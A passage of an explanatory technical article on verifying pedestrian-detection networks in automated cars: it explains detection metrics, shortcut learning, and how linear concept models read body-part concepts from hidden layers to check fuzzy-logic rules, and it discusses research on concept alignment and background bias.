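# Checking perception networks with human-understandable concepts and fuzzy logic

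## Why test accuracy does not show what a perception network relies on

An automated car needs software that describes the road from camera images, including any pedestrians, vehicles and signs. Neural networks now do most of this work. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. A training program adjusts the constants in these steps, using many labelled examples, until the results match the labels. A perception network is a neural network that identifies objects or classes in sensor data, here camera images. Nobody writes down the rules it uses to recognise a pedestrian, so engineers cannot look them up. They judge the network mostly by how often it is right on images held back from training.

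A network can be right for reasons that will fail on another road, so some researchers have tried to check the reasons too. The approach described here uses concepts, which are properties or parts that a person can name and point to in an image, such as "arm", "wheel" or "red". It looks for traces of these concepts in the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, then tests whether the answer fits what people know about the concepts, for instance that limbs belong to people. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, developed this approach for networks that find pedestrians, without changing the networks. Their method uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

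### What an object detector takes in and puts out

In a typical automated car, the perception software receives camera images and passes a list of objects to a planning module, which decides where the car should go (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*). A perception network that produces such a list is called an object detector.

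The network's input is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. An image 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high has about six million numbers. The output is a much shorter list, and each entry has a rectangle (the bounding box), a class, such as "person" or "car", from a fixed set, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The hidden layers are between the input and the output, and each computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. In image networks, the activations form a grid that roughly maps the scene at a lower resolution than the image, with one number per channel at each position. A layer might reduce the image above to a grid of 60 by 34 positions with 256 channels, so that 256 numbers represent each patch of road or pavement. Training does not label these channels. One may respond to vertical edges, and another to a mixture of features that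 has no name.

Most detectors first propose far more boxes than there are objects. A clean-up step then drops every box below a confidence threshold and, where several boxes of the same class overlap heavily, keeps only the most confident. Either rule can cause a missed detection, or false negative, which is an object in the image that has no box in the final output. For example, a threshold of 0.5 removes the box of a pedestrian in shadow if its confidence is 0.45, and the overlap rule can remove the box of a child standing half behind an adult. A false positive is a box in the final output that contains no object of the predicted class.

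Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that failing to detect a vehicle, or detecting one that isn't there, may be hazardous close to the car but harmless far away. They therefore define error patterns such as "a missed object within 20 metres". A plain count of errors over a test set does not separate these from other errors.

On 8 May 2025, an e-scooterist in San Francisco struck an empty, stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move. It did not touch the fallen rider, and the only reported injuries were minor and came from the first collision. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Zoox explained that at speeds below half a metre per second, the software might fail to detect a person lying at certain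 places next to the vehicle, and the vehicle might drive off. Zoox replaced the software on all affected vehicles, up to 270 of them. It did not state which sensor or network had failed to detect the rider.

### Counting the errors

Experiments on concept checks repeatedly use five measures. The examples for precision, recall and the F-score use the same imaginary test set with 100 pedestrians, on which a detector reports 90 boxes, 80 of them correct.

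| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Area that two regions share, divided by the area they cover together | Two 10-by-10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 5: 50 / 150 = 0.33 |
| Precision (P) | Correct reports divided by all reports | 80 / 90 = 0.89 |
| Recall (R) | Objects found divided by objects present | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| F-score with weight β | (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R) | β = 1 gives 0.84; β = 2 gives 0.82 |
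| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Share of all pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive has the higher score | Positives 0.9 and 0.6, negatives 0.7 and 0.2: 3 of 4 pairs, 0.75 |

Researchers commonly count a box as correct if its IoU with the hand-drawn one is at least 0.5. The shifted box in the table would therefore count as a false positive, and the pedestrian would also count as a missed detection because it now has no accepted box. Researchers also use IoU to compare two sets of pixels, such as those a model marks as "leg" and those a person marked.

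The weight β in the F-score sets how much recall matters relative to precision. They count equally at β = 1, and recall counts more at β = 2, which suits a task where missing a pedestrian is worse than raising a false alarm. The imaginary detector scores lower at β = 2 because its recall is lower than its precision.

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve can be drawn for any system that gives a score and needs a threshold. For each threshold, it plots the share of positive cases that score above it against the share of negative cases that do. The area under the curve, or AUC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. However, the AUC can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. For example, if 100 images in a set of 10,000 contain a detection error, a monitor (a check that runs beside the network and raises an alarm) might catch 90 of them while also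 flagging 5% of the good images. That is an excellent point on the ROC curve, but 5% of the 9,900 good images is 495 false alarms, so only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, a precision of 0.15.

### How a shortcut gets a high score

All these measures compare outputs with labels, so they don't show how the network arrived at its outputs. A network can get the right answer through a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a network that has to tell land birds from water birds and could use the landscape behind the bird. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives examples including a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph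 and one that recognised wolves by the snow.

In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) controlled whether the background could serve as a shortcut. They rendered two sets of artificial images of 82 German traffic signs. In the first, each sign stood where the traffic code makes it likely, so the wildlife warning appeared in the countryside and the warning about children in town. In the second, the backgrounds were random. A network trained on the first set can use trees as a clue to the sign.

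Training on matching backgrounds seems to have made the network rely slightly less on the sign itself. The researchers estimated the share of the evidence for each answer that lay on the sign, using Kernel SHAP, a method that hides patches of an image and records how the output changes. For the larger of their two modern networks, with signs seen from the front, the share was 65.9% after training on random backgrounds and 63.3% after training on matching ones. Test accuracy barely reflected this difference. The network trained on matching backgrounds classified 99.89% of the 49,200 test images correctly when the test backgrounds also matched and 99.80% when they were random, which is about 54 mistakes compared with 98.

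On test images with matching backgrounds, networks trained on matching backgrounds beat networks trained on random ones in every comparison, mostly by a few hundredths of a percentage point. An engineer who followed the normal procedure and drew test images from the same roads as the training images would therefore have picked the network that had the background as an extra clue. The margin is tiny because signs are designed to be easy to tell apart. It could be larger for something harder to recognize, such as a person at dusk behind a parked van.

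Sielemann and colleagues also warn against treating every use of the background as a fault. A network needs the edge between a sign and its surroundings to recognize whether the sign is round or triangular. When they trained networks on signs of only one shape, so that shape no longer helped, the share of evidence on the sign rose by roughly three to eight percentage points. A map of where the evidence lies does not show whether the network is using the sign's outline or an unrelated object behind it, such as a tree.

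Such a map also cannot separate clues that sit in the same place. A stop sign is red, has eight sides and carries the word STOP. On real roads the three nearly always appear together, so a network that had learned only the word would pass the same test as one that had learned all three, and the map would highlight the sign in both cases. Snow over the lettering would make the first network fail. To find this out beforehand, an engineer has to check separately whether the network uses redness and eight-sidedness. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, write the expectation as a rule: red and octagonal implies stop sign.

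### Why neither pixels nor output classes can carry the requirement

A detector should find a pedestrian even when something hides part of her. To verify this safety requirement by computer, one has to state it in terms the computer can evaluate, and the two obvious choices are the network's input and its output.

Some requirements can be stated in terms of the input. "If no pixel changes by more than two brightness steps, the class stays the same" is a statement about numbers, and there is a large literature on proving or refuting statements of this type. The requirement about the hidden pedestrian would need a condition on six million numbers that is true exactly when the image contains a partly hidden person. Nobody can write that condition by hand, and the network would be unnecessary if somebody could. Engineers can and should collect images of half-hidden people, label them and measure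 recall, but this measures performance only on those images. Images on the road have no labels, so there is no way to compute whether the network has failed on the current one.

The output does consist of symbols, but too few of them. Every additional class requires more labelling, as Schwalbe and colleagues note, so a detector usually has classes such as "person" and "car" but not "arm" or "wheel". These classes are still enough to catch some nonsensical outputs. For example, Pavlitska and colleagues mention pedestrians who float in mid-air, which a rule can catch using only the bounding boxes. But such a rule can't catch a missed pedestrian, because there is no box to check and the list of objects is the same as if the pedestrian weren't there.

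It would help if some sign of a pedestrian survived inside the system even when the final list of detected objects omits her. This may have happened in a San Francisco crash on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them. A rule linking legs to people would have had that detection as input, at least briefly. The published material does not show what the network's hidden layers contained, so it is unclear whether such a rule would have changed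 the outcome.

### The check in three steps

Schwalbe and colleagues apply the rule at the only place left, between the network's input and output. Their example is "heads and limbs belong to a person".

1. Read the concepts. For each body part, engineers attach a concept model, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, to a hidden layer of the finished detector, whose own constants stay as they are. For every position in the image it gives a confidence that an arm, say, or a leg is there.

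2. Combine them in a rule. For each position the rule reads: if there is a body part here, then the detector has found a person here or close by. The confidences go in as they are, with no rounding to yes or no, and fuzzy logic turns them into one number between 0 (rule broken) and 1 (rule kept). If the concept model gives "leg" 0.9 and the detector gives "person" only 0.1 in that area, one common formula yields 0.2.

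3. Act on the score. This needs no labels for the images under test, so it works on a moving car as well as in the laboratory. In the laboratory, engineers can pull out the test images with the lowest scores and study what went wrong, or compare two networks by their average score. On the road, a monitor can raise an alarm wherever the score falls too low, and because each score belongs to a position in the image, the car can brake for a leg in its lane and ignore one far from its path.

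## Reading a concept out of a trained network

A pedestrian detector has an output for "person" but none for "leg". Engineers can add one by attaching a concept model, a classifier that takes the activations of a single hidden layer as input. They first freeze the detector's parameters so that training changes only the concept model. The detector's bounding boxes therefore stay the same, and the check's findings apply to the network that will be in the car.

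### Building a concept model

Suppose the engineers choose the layer from the earlier example, a grid of 60 by 34 positions with 256 channels. They run labelled images through the frozen network and record this layer's activations. For every position they then have 256 numbers and a label, "leg" or "no leg". A training program looks for the 256 weights and one offset that best separate the two groups. If a₁ to a₂₅₆ are the activations at a position, w₁ to w₂₅₆ the weights and b the offset, the position's score is

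s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₅₆a₂₅₆ + b

and the sigmoid function turns the score into a confidence between 0 and 1:

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose there are three channels, with weights 1.5, −2 and 0.5, and the offset is −1. A position with activations 2, 0.5 and 1 has the score 3 − 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a confidence of 0.82. A neighbouring position with activations 0.2, 1 and 0 has the score −2.7 and a confidence of 0.06.

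The same weights apply to each grid position separately, an operation called a 1×1 convolution. The result is a coarse map in which each value stands for about 32 by 32 pixels of the image. To compare the map with labels or with the detector's boxes, engineers enlarge it by bilinear upscaling, which interpolates values between grid positions. If they upscale the scores before applying the sigmoid, the point halfway between the two positions above has a score of −0.6 and a confidence of 0.35.

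The 256 weights form the concept vector. The activations at a position are a point in a 256-dimensional space, and the concept vector is the direction in which the confidence for "leg" rises fastest. The offset sets how far a point must lie in that direction to count as a leg.

Researchers keep concept models this simple because a large classifier could learn to recognise legs by itself from almost any representation of the image, so its success would reveal little about the detector. A linear model can succeed only if the detector has already computed features that make legs easy to distinguish.

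### One score per image or one per position

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector for networks that classify whole images. Its method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), treats all the activations of a layer as one list. To get a vector for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. In the example layer, the list and the concept vector would each have 522,240 entries. The classifier gives one score per image, so it can detect stripes in an image but not locate them.

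Kim and colleagues test whether a network's prediction of a class depends on a concept. They calculate how the score for "zebra" changes if the activations move a tiny step in the direction of the "striped" vector. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which the zebra score rises. Since even a random set of photographs produces some vector, they retrain the concept vector, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5.

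They also tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether a network had relied on the caption or the object. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these results. Fifty people who looked at maps of the important pixels correctly judged whether the caption or the object mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

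A score for the whole image isn't enough to check the rule that limbs belong to people. If a detector finds one pedestrian and misses another, "there is a leg in this image" and "there is a person in this image" are both true, so the rule holds despite the missed pedestrian.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, produced a score for each position. An earlier method, Network Dissection, had matched every concept with the single channel that fitted it best. Fong and Vedaldi combined all the channels of a layer:

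M = σ( Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ] )

Here σ is the sigmoid, Aₖ is the activation of channel k, and the square bracket is 1 if the activation exceeds a threshold Tₖ and 0 otherwise. Each threshold lets through only the highest 0.5% of the channel's activations. The labels came from Broden, a collection of over 60,000 images with hand-marked pixels for 682 of its concepts.

They tested this mainly on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In its last convolutional layer, the combination marked the right pixels at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts. Most of the remaining concepts had fewer than 100 training examples or covered less than 1% of the image on average. Channels were also shared between concepts. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so labelling each channel with a single concept would often be wrong.

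### Making it work for body parts

Net2Vec did badly on object parts, which a rule about limbs needs, with an average IoU below 0.05. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, pointed out that a concept model can reach such a score by marking every pixel of every image. For example, if legs cover 4% of all pixels, marking everything gives an IoU of 0.04.

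Schwalbe, then at the car supplier Continental, kept the linear model but changed how it is trained, first by removing the activation thresholds. Calculating them requires holding the activations of the whole data set in memory at once, which is impractical for a large detector, and leaving them out made no noticeable difference.

The next change was to the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Because few pixels show a leg, a model that marks nothing is right almost everywhere. Net2Vec had compensated by giving the rare pixels more weight. Schwalbe used the Dice loss instead:

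Dice loss = 1 − 2 · Σ(M · M′) / (ΣM + ΣM′)

M is the labelled mask, M′ is the predicted one, and the sums run over all pixels. Pixels that are 0 in both masks add nothing to the sums, so the large empty background cannot lower the loss. If legs cover 1% of the image, marking nothing gives a loss of 1 and marking everything gives 0.98. The fraction is the pixel-level F-score with β = 1.

The remaining changes concerned the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Schwalbe replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight, and used steps ten times larger. Each step used 8 images instead of 64, and training ran for at most five passes through the data instead of Net2Vec's 30.

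The labels came from MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had marked people's joints and eyes as points. Schwalbe drew lines between the points for arms and legs, and dots at the eyes, at the wrists for hands, and at the ankles for feet. Where a person's height could be estimated, the lines' width was 2.5% of that height, or about 4 centimetres for an adult. A concept model that marked the full width of a thigh would therefore lose points for the correct pixels outside the line.

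The study covered AlexNet, VGG16 (a larger image classifier) and Mask R-CNN, an object detector itself trained on MS COCO. Mask R-CNN clearly gave the best concept models. The concept models for hands and feet were poor in AlexNet and VGG16, perhaps because the labels were rough and the grids coarse.

Schwalbe and colleagues later compared losses on Mask R-CNN. Averaged over five body parts, the IoU was 0.263 with the Dice loss and 0.047 with the class-weighted loss. For their rule check they used the unweighted cross-entropy loss, because the Dice loss makes the confidences less trustworthy as truth values. For each body part, the table gives the IoU with unweighted cross-entropy, at the confidence cut-off that worked best, and the block of layers that the concept model read. EfficientDet D1 is a smaller object detector.

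| Body part | Mask R-CNN: IoU | Block | EfficientDet D1: IoU | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.436 | 3 | 0.340 | 5 |
| Arm | 0.330 | 4 | 0.305 | 6 |
| Leg | 0.326 | 3 | 0.310 | 5 |
| Ankle | 0.210 | 3 | 0.142 | 4 |
| Wrist | 0.184 | 4 | 0.150 | 6 |

These scores are still modest. When the marked area and the labelled area are the same size, an IoU of 0.33 means half of the marked pixels are correct. The thin lines in the labels explain some of the shortfall for arms and legs, but nobody has measured how much. A rule about limbs can work with blurred outlines as long as the marked area stays on the person.

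The jump from 0.047 to 0.263 also shows that a low score is easy to misread. An engineer who had stopped at Net2Vec's settings could have concluded that the detector holds no usable information about arms and legs, which would be worrying because it has to find a pedestrian by her face or legs when a parked car hides the rest. The detector did hold that information, but the concept model was trained too poorly to extract it. A low score may therefore only reflect poor training of the concept model, although a high score is good evidence that a network represents the concept.

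### Choosing the layer

Early layers have a fine grid, but each position depends on only a small patch of the image. In later layers, the grid is coarser and each position depends on a larger patch. A concept model needs a layer where the patch is large enough to contain the concept and the grid is fine enough to locate it.

*Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) describes a small traffic-sign network in which each position in the third layer covered at most 18 by 18 pixels, too few to tell the digit 3 from the digit 5. The concept model worked once its input was a window of 4 by 3 positions. Larger windows helped only slightly in AlexNet and VGG16, and researchers cannot compare concept vectors from windows of different sizes because the vectors have different lengths.

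The best layer also depends on the concept. Kim and colleagues recognised colours accurately at every depth, whereas accuracy for objects rose towards the output. In Schwalbe's 2021 study, later layers were mostly best for body parts. According to the thesis, small parts such as eyes and wrists tend to appear in earlier layers than arms and legs. However, the table above fits this poorly, since in both detectors the best block for the wrist was the same as for the arm and later than for the leg.

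In practice, engineers train a concept model on every candidate layer and keep the best, which is practical because each model has only a few hundred weights. If a rule combines "arm" from one layer with "leg" from another, the two grids then have to be brought to the same size by upscaling. Transformers, the type of network behind language models and many recent image models, also require a choice of layer. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) notes that finding a concept vector in a transformer requires choosing both a layer and a position in the input, possibly by trying many.

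### Do related body parts have similar vectors?

Concept vectors also allow checks on the network itself, before anyone writes a rule. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Fong and Vedaldi found that the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) when they trained the vectors to mark a concept's pixels. When they trained the vectors to recognise whole images instead, the nearest neighbours were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). The whole-image vectors seem to reflect which things appear together in photographs, while the pixel vectors seem to reflect which things look alike. This is another reason to use scores per position when a rule has to treat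 a limb and a person as separate things.

Schwalbe applied the measure to body parts. A person would expect an arm to resemble a hand more than an eye, and the similarities in a sensible network should follow the same pattern. They did in all three networks. No pair of body parts had a negative similarity, the eye was least similar to the rest, the hand was most similar to the arm, and the foot was most similar to the leg.

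If the check fails, for example because "arm" is nearer to "eye" than to "hand", the network may be grouping things by features that have nothing to do with the body. The thesis gives the example of a detector that mistakes dotted patterns on clothes for eyes. Engineers could then test the detector on images with such patterns.

Passing the check is weaker evidence. The lines marking the arms end at the wrist, where the dot marking the hand is, so the two concept models shared some positive examples and would probably have had similar vectors anyway. AlexNet and VGG16 also passed, although they had learned to classify photographs, not to find pedestrians. The check can therefore reveal an unusual network, but passing it is little evidence that a network does its task well.

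### Do near and far people share one representation?

A leg close to the car covers many more pixels than one across the junction. A network could learn near and distant legs as unrelated things. If its training data then had few distant people, it would be poor at finding them even if it found near ones well, and an average over all test images could hide this weakness.

To look for such a split, Schwalbe estimated each person's height in pixels from the distances between the marked joints, using standard body proportions. Limbs that point towards the camera look too short, so Schwalbe used the largest estimate available for each person. This worked for about 46% of the labelled people, and Schwalbe sorted them into four categories by height. The last column of the table gives the distance at which a person 1.7 metres tall would have this height in pixels if the camera's image were 1,920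 pixels wide and covered 60 degrees.

| Category | Height relative to the image | Height in a 400-pixel image | Distance in the example camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.20–0.38 | 80–152 pixels | 35–19 m |
| Middle | 0.38–0.71 | 152–284 pixels | 19–10 m |
| Close | 0.71–1.33 | 284–532 pixels | 10–5 m |
| Very close | 1.33–2.50 | 532–1,000 pixels | 5–3 m |

The experiments used the first three categories, each of which had more than 10,000 training examples for every body part. Schwalbe compared them in three ways:

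1. Concept models trained on people of all sizes, tested on each size separately. The IoU differed between sizes, but by no more than Schwalbe expected from the measure itself, which punishes small errors more on small objects.

2. Concept models trained on one size only. If near and far legs had separate representations, a model specialised in far legs should beat the general one on far legs. The specialised models did no better, and some did worse.

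3. The vectors themselves. In the best layers, the vector for each single size had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector for all sizes, and "far" differed most.

Schwalbe concluded that the representation is mostly independent of size. The independence is only partial, because a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Even the best weighted sum of the single-size vectors did not fully reproduce the general one.

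Only AlexNet and VGG16 went through the second test, so the evidence for a shared representation is weaker for Mask R-CNN, the one real detector. Schwalbe also left out people below 80 pixels, who would be more than 35 metres away from the example camera. A car at 100 km/h covers that distance in about 1.3 seconds, so a detector on a country road has to find people who appear smaller than those in this study.

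### What the labels cost

The work needed to collect examples of a concept depends on how precisely someone has to mark it. For a whole-image vector, a folder of pictures can be enough. Kim and colleagues used 30 images per concept from a search engine to find that a network associated dumbbells with arms. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that pictures without the concept take almost no effort to collect, because nearly any random image will do.

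Scoring each position requires masks, which take much longer to draw than whole-image labels take to assign. In Net2Vec's whole-image tests on the last layer of AlexNet, a single channel did better than the combination of channels for 133 concepts, 103 of which had 20 or fewer positive training examples. Schwalbe avoided drawing masks by deriving them from existing labels of joint positions. This isn't possible for many concepts a safety engineer might want, such as "pushchair handle". Net2Vec also needs a separate model for each concept, as *CE-FAM* (2025) points out, though each model is tiny.

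### Attaching concepts or building them in

The alternative is to build the concepts into the network from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed list of concepts, such as "wheel" and "windscreen", and then calculates its final answer from these predictions alone. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes both approaches in one mathematical scheme.

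With a bottleneck, an engineer can be certain that the answer depends on the concept predictions. An attached concept model shows only that a layer contains information about legs, which the detector might ignore. TCAV's sensitivity score partly addresses this, but it measures only the effect of a tiny change in the activations.

In return, the builder of a bottleneck model must choose the concepts before training and usually has to label the training images with them. A concept missing from the list cannot contribute to the answer. Some designs relax this limit by passing on a vector per concept instead of one number. Kůr and colleagues note that such vectors can carry information beyond the concept, which makes it less certain that the answer depends only on the listed concepts. An attached model does not change the detector, and engineers can add a new concept whenever they write a new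 rule. This suits a car maker that buys a finished detector or has already tested one at great expense.

### Concept extraction in 2025 and 2026

The basic method has changed little. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) still starts from a linear classifier on a hidden layer, and describes two variants. The first replaces the classifier with the difference between the average activations of examples with the concept and those without it. *ConEx* (2026) uses this variant because earlier work had found it more robust to disturbances than a trained classifier. The second variant allows a curved boundary, so the concept corresponds to a region of activation space instead of a direction. All three methods depend on the examples, and a different sample can give a noticeably different vector.

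Newer methods mostly try to avoid the labels. *CAFD* (2026) takes its concepts from a model trained on images with text. Other methods search the activations for recurring patterns. ICE, one of the methods that Kůr and colleagues analyse, approximates the activations at each position as a weighted sum of a small set of directions, with no negative weights. A person then names each direction by looking at the images in which it is strong.

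Kůr and colleagues prove that if such a set of directions can closely rebuild the layer's activations, the network's output can also be closely recovered from the concepts, within a margin that depends on how sharply the output reacts to changes in the layer. A few chosen concepts, such as "arm" and "leg", lack this guarantee because they can't rebuild the layer on their own. But discovered patterns are harder to use for rule checking, because a pattern may match no word, or match something like "leg on grass". A rule about limbs needs "leg", so a safety engineer still has to start from labelled examples or carefully check what a discovered pattern responds to.

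## Whether a concept model detects the concept it is named after

A concept model gets its name from the person who labelled its training images, but training does not force it to detect the concept it is named after. For example, legs in street photographs usually appear above pavement and below a coat. A model that had learned to mark pavement edges or the lower halves of coats would often be right about legs, and its test results could look good.

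A concept model with a good score invites three claims:

- Detectability: the layer's activations contain enough information to tell places with legs from places without.
- Alignment: the concept model responds to legs, not to something that tends to accompany them.
- Use: the detector's own output depends on this information.

A layer can encode legs while the concept model named "legs" has learned to detect pavement instead, and the detector may use neither. The concept model's accuracy is evidence only about whether the concept can be detected in the layer, and even that evidence needs careful interpretation.

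Engineers use linear models because they are too simple to recognise legs by themselves, but even a linear model can fit almost anything when it has few examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained whole-image concept models for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. All 148 models classified their training images perfectly. This layer has about 100,000 activations at the usual image size, so with only 100 training images a linear model can reproduce nearly any labelling, including a random one. Showing that a concept is detectable therefore requires testing the model on images held back from training.

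### A concept model trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then tested whether held-out accuracy shows alignment. They took every object from the Broden collection that appeared in at least 150 images and covered at least 1% of the image area, such as "building", "dog" and "car". For each one, say "horse", they did the following:

1. Train an ordinary concept model on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.

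2. Run it on further images without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.

3. Train a second concept model with these 50 errors as its positive examples and the 50 horse-free images from step 1 as its negative examples. The second model never receives a picture of a horse.

4. Test both on the same 100 images with horses and 100 without.

Averaged over the 148 concepts, the ordinary models had an accuracy of 81% and the models trained on errors had 74%. Guessing would give 50%. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

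The errors suggest what the models had learned. Images wrongly classified as containing a car showed roads and buildings, and those wrongly classified as containing a building showed sky. For "dog", the errors mostly showed other animals, which makes the result less damning than it looks. Cats also have fur and four legs, so a model trained on cats can recognise dogs by features that dogs do have. The 74% therefore reflects both background clues and features that similar objects share.

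The similarity of 0.62 is also partly a result of the setup, because the ordinary model selected the second model's positive examples and both models used the same negative ones. The accuracy is the stronger finding because it shows that a model trained without any examples of the concept can score within seven points of the normal result. An engineer who saw only "74% on held-out images" could not tell that the model had been trained this way.

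Poor alignment can cause two kinds of error when checking a rule about limbs. A "leg" model that responds to pavement causes false alarms on empty streets. A "leg" model that responds to whole, upright pedestrians is more dangerous, because its confidence may be low where the detector misses someone, and the rule then counts as satisfied despite the miss.

### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure. Hard accuracy is the accuracy after pasting the objects onto random backgrounds, so that pasture no longer helps to find a horse. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for a concept that lies on the object. To calculate it, they split the model's score into one contribution per grid position, keep the positive contributions and divide those inside the object's mask by the total. Augmentation robustness measures how far the activations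 move along the concept vector when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or changes the background:

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

Here v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, and Δz is the change in the activations. R is 1 if the change has no component along the concept vector. All their methods scored above 0.9 on this measure, but in a space of 100,000 dimensions a random vector would score about 0.997, because it is nearly at right angles to any change. High robustness is therefore useful only in a concept model that also detects the concept.

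They compared five ways of training, each in two versions. In the first version, every position in the grid has its own weights, as in TCAV. In the second, all positions share one weight per channel, so the concept model is translation-invariant, meaning it gives the same score wherever a feature appears. The table lists results for separate weights before the slash and shared weights after it.

| Training method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
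|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on whole-image labels | 0.829 / 0.848 | 0.551 / 0.571 | 0.161 / 0.186 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.804 / 0.823 | 0.535 / 0.539 | 0.143 / 0.155 |
| Pixel masks | 0.633 / 0.728 | 0.590 / 0.607 | 0.231 / 0.225 |
| Average of classifier and mask vectors | 0.831 / 0.848 | 0.571 / 0.586 | 0.193 / 0.205 |
| Classifier and mask losses together | 0.815 / 0.821 | 0.544 / 0.547 | 0.147 / 0.152 |

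On random backgrounds, the ordinary classifier's accuracy falls from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this drop may come from the pasting, since cut-out objects are unusual inputs for ResNet50. But the models trained on masks lose much less, so the pasting cannot explain all of it.

With separate weights for each grid position, a model for "building" can rely on the upper corners, where sky indicates an outdoor photograph. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this problem in several concept models, and sharing the weights across positions made it much rarer. More training images also helped, except for concept models computed as the difference between averages. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show grass, the one without grass hardly moves the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it.

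Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to repair a vector by subtracting the part it shares with the vector trained on errors. Synthetic images that strongly activate the "car" vector then contained much less road and vegetation. At a similarity of 0.62, the subtraction removes about 38% of the vector's squared length, which may include some of what represents cars. They suspect that subtracting several such vectors could help, but note that this assumes subtraction works better than training on more of the difficult negative images.

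### Are concept models trained on pixel masks safer?

The concept models for the limb rule use pixel masks and share their weights across positions, a combination that did best on hard accuracy and nearly best on the segmentation score. Masks help because they give the model many examples of pavement labelled "not leg", taken from the same photographs as the legs. However, even the model with the best segmentation score in the table places more than three quarters of its positive evidence outside the object. Each position's activations also depend on a patch of the image that can include the surroundings.

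Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested how much an object's background affects these models. They used 20 concepts from one public data set and 50 from another, all whole objects rather than body parts, in seven networks, including two object detectors, YOLOv5s and DETR. They cut out each object, pasted it onto ten kinds of scene, and compared the IoU on each kind with the IoU on arbitrary backgrounds.

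Engine rooms were hard for nearly every concept and lowered the IoU for cars by 27.5%. Roads lowered it by 9.7% for street signs, 6.8% for cars and 2.3% for people, but by only 0.1% for horses. These are relative changes, so an IoU of 0.50 for street signs would fall to about 0.45. The researchers call the drop on roads alarming. The drop for people is small, and their IoU on roads rose by 1.9% with a variant that trains one vector per image and averages the vectors. The drop for street signs is more worrying, because they stand beside roads, where the concept models should work best.

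A drop like this can come from the examples used to train the concept model or from the network itself. To separate these causes, the researchers retrained the concept models on objects with randomised backgrounds. Any improvement suggests that the original examples were a cause, though the remaining weakness may come from the network. The retrained models did clearly better on random backgrounds and little or no worse on the original photographs. "Cow", "dog" and "person" were among the concepts that improved most.

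The remedy needed only one pasted version per training image, and a single late layer gave nearly the same results as several. The study did not test whether a concept model's weakness on some background predicts that the network will fail there, so such a weakness gives engineers a reason to test the network on that background but does not show that it fails.

### Training the same concept model twice

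If two engineers train a "leg" model on the same detector and get very different vectors, at least one vector is a poor account of how the detector represents legs. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, combine this worry with detectability in one number:

stability = separability × consistency

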